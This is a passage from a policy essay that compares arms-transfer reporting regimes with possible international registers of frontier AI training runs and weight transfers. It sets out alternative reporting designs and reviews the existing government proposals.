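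A better form would have a short public entry giving the developer's name, a broad range for the training compute, the country where the training took place, and any country that received the weights. The exact compute, the address of the data centre and the security measures would go in an annex for governments. Companies would object to the public entry, and researchers would object to the annex. The annex would also be a tempting target for spies, and officials might use it to hide information that is merely embarrassing.

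European governments already share sensitive export information with each other. Under a binding EU rule, a member state that refuses an arms export licence must inform the others, and any state that wants to approve essentially the same deal must first consult the one that refused. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a buyer who was refused model weights by one country to get them from another. Such a rule would be much harder to apply between the United States and China.

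### One set of figures for several forms

For its exchange, the OSCE asks governments only for a copy of their UN arms return. For 2018, 34 UN members shared a return through the OSCE, but Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar could find only 17 of them in the UN's public records. Nine other governments had reported to the UN but not to the OSCE.

From 2016 to 2018, 74 or 75 states a year reported to at least one of the three main systems (the Register, the treaty and the OSCE). But the number of Register returns available online fell from 52 for 2017 to 36 for 2018. So part of the apparent growth in secrecy was probably governments not sending the Register a report they had already prepared for another system.

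The checkbox that lets the UN reuse treaty reports has fixed some of this. By Nijs's figures, about 49 of the 70 treaty reports for 2025 were public, and the secretariat sent 41 to the UN, so automatically copying every public report would now add little.

AI developers face a similar set of forms from the EU, American states and the OECD, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises the possibility of "reporting fatigue". A common form would save work, but every body that used it would have to agree on definitions and on later changes. Camelli and de Mooij expect governments invested in the G7's Hiroshima Process to resist UN coordination. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar think it would be hard to merge the arms forms for much the same reason, and suggest software that fills in several forms from one set of data. An AI register could start with agreed definitions of a few items,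 such as training compute and the date a run ends, and let each regime keep its own form.

### Help for governments without staff

The best evidence that help increases reporting comes from the UN's Programme of Action on small arms, under which states report every two years on their controls. The share of low-income states reporting rose from 30 percent in 2014 to 53 percent in 2018, when a record 120 states reported. Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar suggest a simpler form and EU-funded regional workshops as possible causes. Some of the gain may have been lost since then, as UNODA counted 100 reports in 2024.

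Other help has achieved less. The EU in 2015 and a UN trust fund in 2019 paid for work on a West African database of arms transfers, which still didn't exist in 2020. The Arms Trade Treaty has an online reporting tool, but only six governments used it for 2025, down from 13 for 2018. Starting with reminders would be cheaper. As of July 2019, UNODA neither confirmed receiving returns nor followed up with states that missed the deadline.

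For AI, such help would matter most to governments that host foreign data centres or receive model weights, since few poor countries train frontier models. Donors would have to pay for it, and the United States has already opposed spending more on the arms register.

### When a large reporter leaves

The UN publishes every arms return, so the United States can stop reporting and still read everyone else's. A confidential exchange could instead show the annexes only to governments that file their own reports, with a nil return counting as a report so that poor countries could take part. A country that left would then lose access to the annexes, but if it had most of the training runs, the remaining members would lose more than it did.

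Belfield proposes a stronger penalty, under which countries could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. This could work well on countries that depend on imported chips. It would do little to constrain the United States, whose export controls the plan partly builds on.

The White House justified leaving the Register and other bodies by saying that they promoted "global governance" and other programmes that conflict with American sovereignty, The Independent reported. The National Association for Gun Rights' *United States Withdraws from United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* welcomed the decision because the reports include small arms. Nothing suggests that this group caused the withdrawal. But the UN added small arms partly to attract governments in Africa and Latin America, which gave an American lobby a reason to oppose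 the Register. A low compute threshold for AI developers could create similar opposition by covering universities and small companies that publish open-weight models.

### One model in three countries

Suppose a developer based in Country A trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a rented data centre in Country B. It then sends a copy of the weights to a company in Country C that has bought a licence to run them. At the H100 speed used earlier (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second), the training run takes about 208 million chip-hours, or roughly 87,000 chips for 100 days.

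Under a voluntary register of states, this could go unrecorded even if A and B both filed honest returns. If A counts only goods that leave its territory, as the Netherlands does with arms, it has nothing to report, because the weights were never in A. If B counts transfers of title and control, as the United States did, it has nothing to report either, because nobody in B owned the weights. Only C would have a transfer to declare, and importers are the least reliable reporters. The training run would appear only if A or B accepted an invitation to report it, and each could reasonably say the other should report it.

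A national duty on developers does much better if A's law covers its companies wherever they train, because the developer must then tell A about the run and the copy in C. But A has to rely on the developer's own account. If the developer claims to have used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below a threshold of 10²⁶, it doesn't have to file at all. B and C learn nothing unless A tells them.

The third design also requires the data centre's owner to report its chip-hours to B, which passes the figure on to A. In this case the owner reports 208 million. If the developer had used only 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its chips would have averaged about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 12 percent of their peak speed instead of the usual 40. The developer may not have lied, since it could have spent much of the time on failed runs or smaller experiments, but A's regulator would know to ask how the chips were used.

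This second report is much less useful for checking the copy in C. The owner in B can see that a lot of data left the building but not what it was. The licensee may need only a few dozen chips to run the model, far too few to require a report from the computer owner in C. There would be a second report of the copy only if the licensee also had to confirm receipt.

| | Voluntary register of states | National duty on developers | Duty on developers and computer owners, with sharing |
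| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training run | Recorded if A or B volunteers it | Recorded in A | Recorded in A and B |
| Copy sent to C | Recorded if A, B or C counts it as a transfer and reports it | Recorded in A | Recorded in A |
| Who can lawfully stay silent | Everyone | The data centre's owner and the licensee | The licensee |
| What a second report could reveal | A transfer that one state left out | Nothing, as there is no second report | A hidden or understated training run |
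| What the public sees | All returns | Whatever A publishes | Whatever the governments publish |

The third design is the most informative, but it depends on the most conditions. B must have its own law and be willing to share what it learns. If the developer owns the data centre, both reports come from the same company. Cloud providers might also lose business to countries outside the arrangement, and would certainly raise this as an objection.

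### What governments have proposed to share

Belfield's plan comes closest to the third design. Developers would tell their government about frontier training runs in advance, describe their security and share the results of safety tests. Data-centre owners would report large sites and large computing jobs for foreign customers, which is the report B needs in the example. The international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would develop into an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. This agency would align national rules and monitor whether countries kept to them.

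The UN's efforts are broader and much less specific. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The Dialogue doesn't negotiate agreements, and it received no new money from the UN's regular budget.

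Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, wanted the Dialogue to work towards an agreement with annexes. One annex would set disclosure thresholds and basic transparency requirements for frontier models. Another would define the minimum documentation every country should ask for, with templates countries could use to recognise each other's rules. The scientific panel would depend on the companies' cooperation to collect and validate safety data.

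Costa Rica made a smaller proposal at the Dialogue itself. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate called for consistent documentation, comparable risk classifications and "interoperable incident reporting" before the next session, in New York in May 2027. Both proposals would make national reports easier to compare, but neither would have states list training runs or the countries that receive weights.

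Governments have shown little sign yet of wanting such a list. In their summary on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, the co-chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the need for cooperation. The Global Network Initiative complained in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the discussions seldom made clear the responsibilities of each party, including the companies that build frontier models.

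Richer countries have talked about sharing incident reports, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists among the subjects of the 2026 G7 summit. Sharing these reports might have helped in a case like the Medicare breach, but governments would learn nothing from them about a training run that went smoothly.

The UN's disarmament advisory board may offer a more promising opening. It is reviewing transparency measures in both traditional and emerging fields and will make its full recommendations in June 2027, according to UNIDIR (2026).

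### Compulsory at home, voluntary abroad

Governments could also combine a legal reporting duty on companies at home with a voluntary register between states. This would not require a treaty, and two or three countries could start on their own. In the example, A would publish an entry for one training run in B and one transfer to C, and B would publish an entry for one very large foreign customer. Anyone could compare the two countries' entries, as they can with arms returns.

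The Register's better participants already work roughly this way. Germany's ordinance on reporting weapons of war, lexmea's *Kriegswaffenmeldeverordnung*, contains general reporting duties and a section on offences, which the country's export control office can penalise. Holtom and colleagues found in 2022 that the 15 largest exporters in the Arms Trade Treaty had filed every yearly report, although some file late.

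Treaty obligations alone have sometimes produced few reports. The Kinshasa Convention, a Central African treaty on small arms, requires its members to report to the UN Register. It had eight members by mid-2020, and Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar found that none had reported for 2016–18. A similar convention in the Americas requires its members to report the weapons they acquire. Only eight of its 17 members have ever done so, and none appears to have reported on any year after 2014.

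The weak point is the step from the ministry to the register. A government can collect complete figures and then publish only some of them, as Poland did with its arms imports, or stop publishing altogether. National law could cover this step too, by requiring the ministry to file internationally by a fixed date. President Trump's memorandum told agencies to withdraw from UN bodies only as far as the law allowed, so a statute requiring the American arms return might have kept the United States reporting. Governments would object to binding themselves, and a legislature could later repeal the law, but repeal takes more than the signature that ended the American duty to report training runs.

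Some of the national rules this design needs already exist, but they cover different things. If the EU, China and the United States each gave a common register the information they now require companies to report, it would list large models on the European market, Chinese technology exports and almost nothing from the United States.
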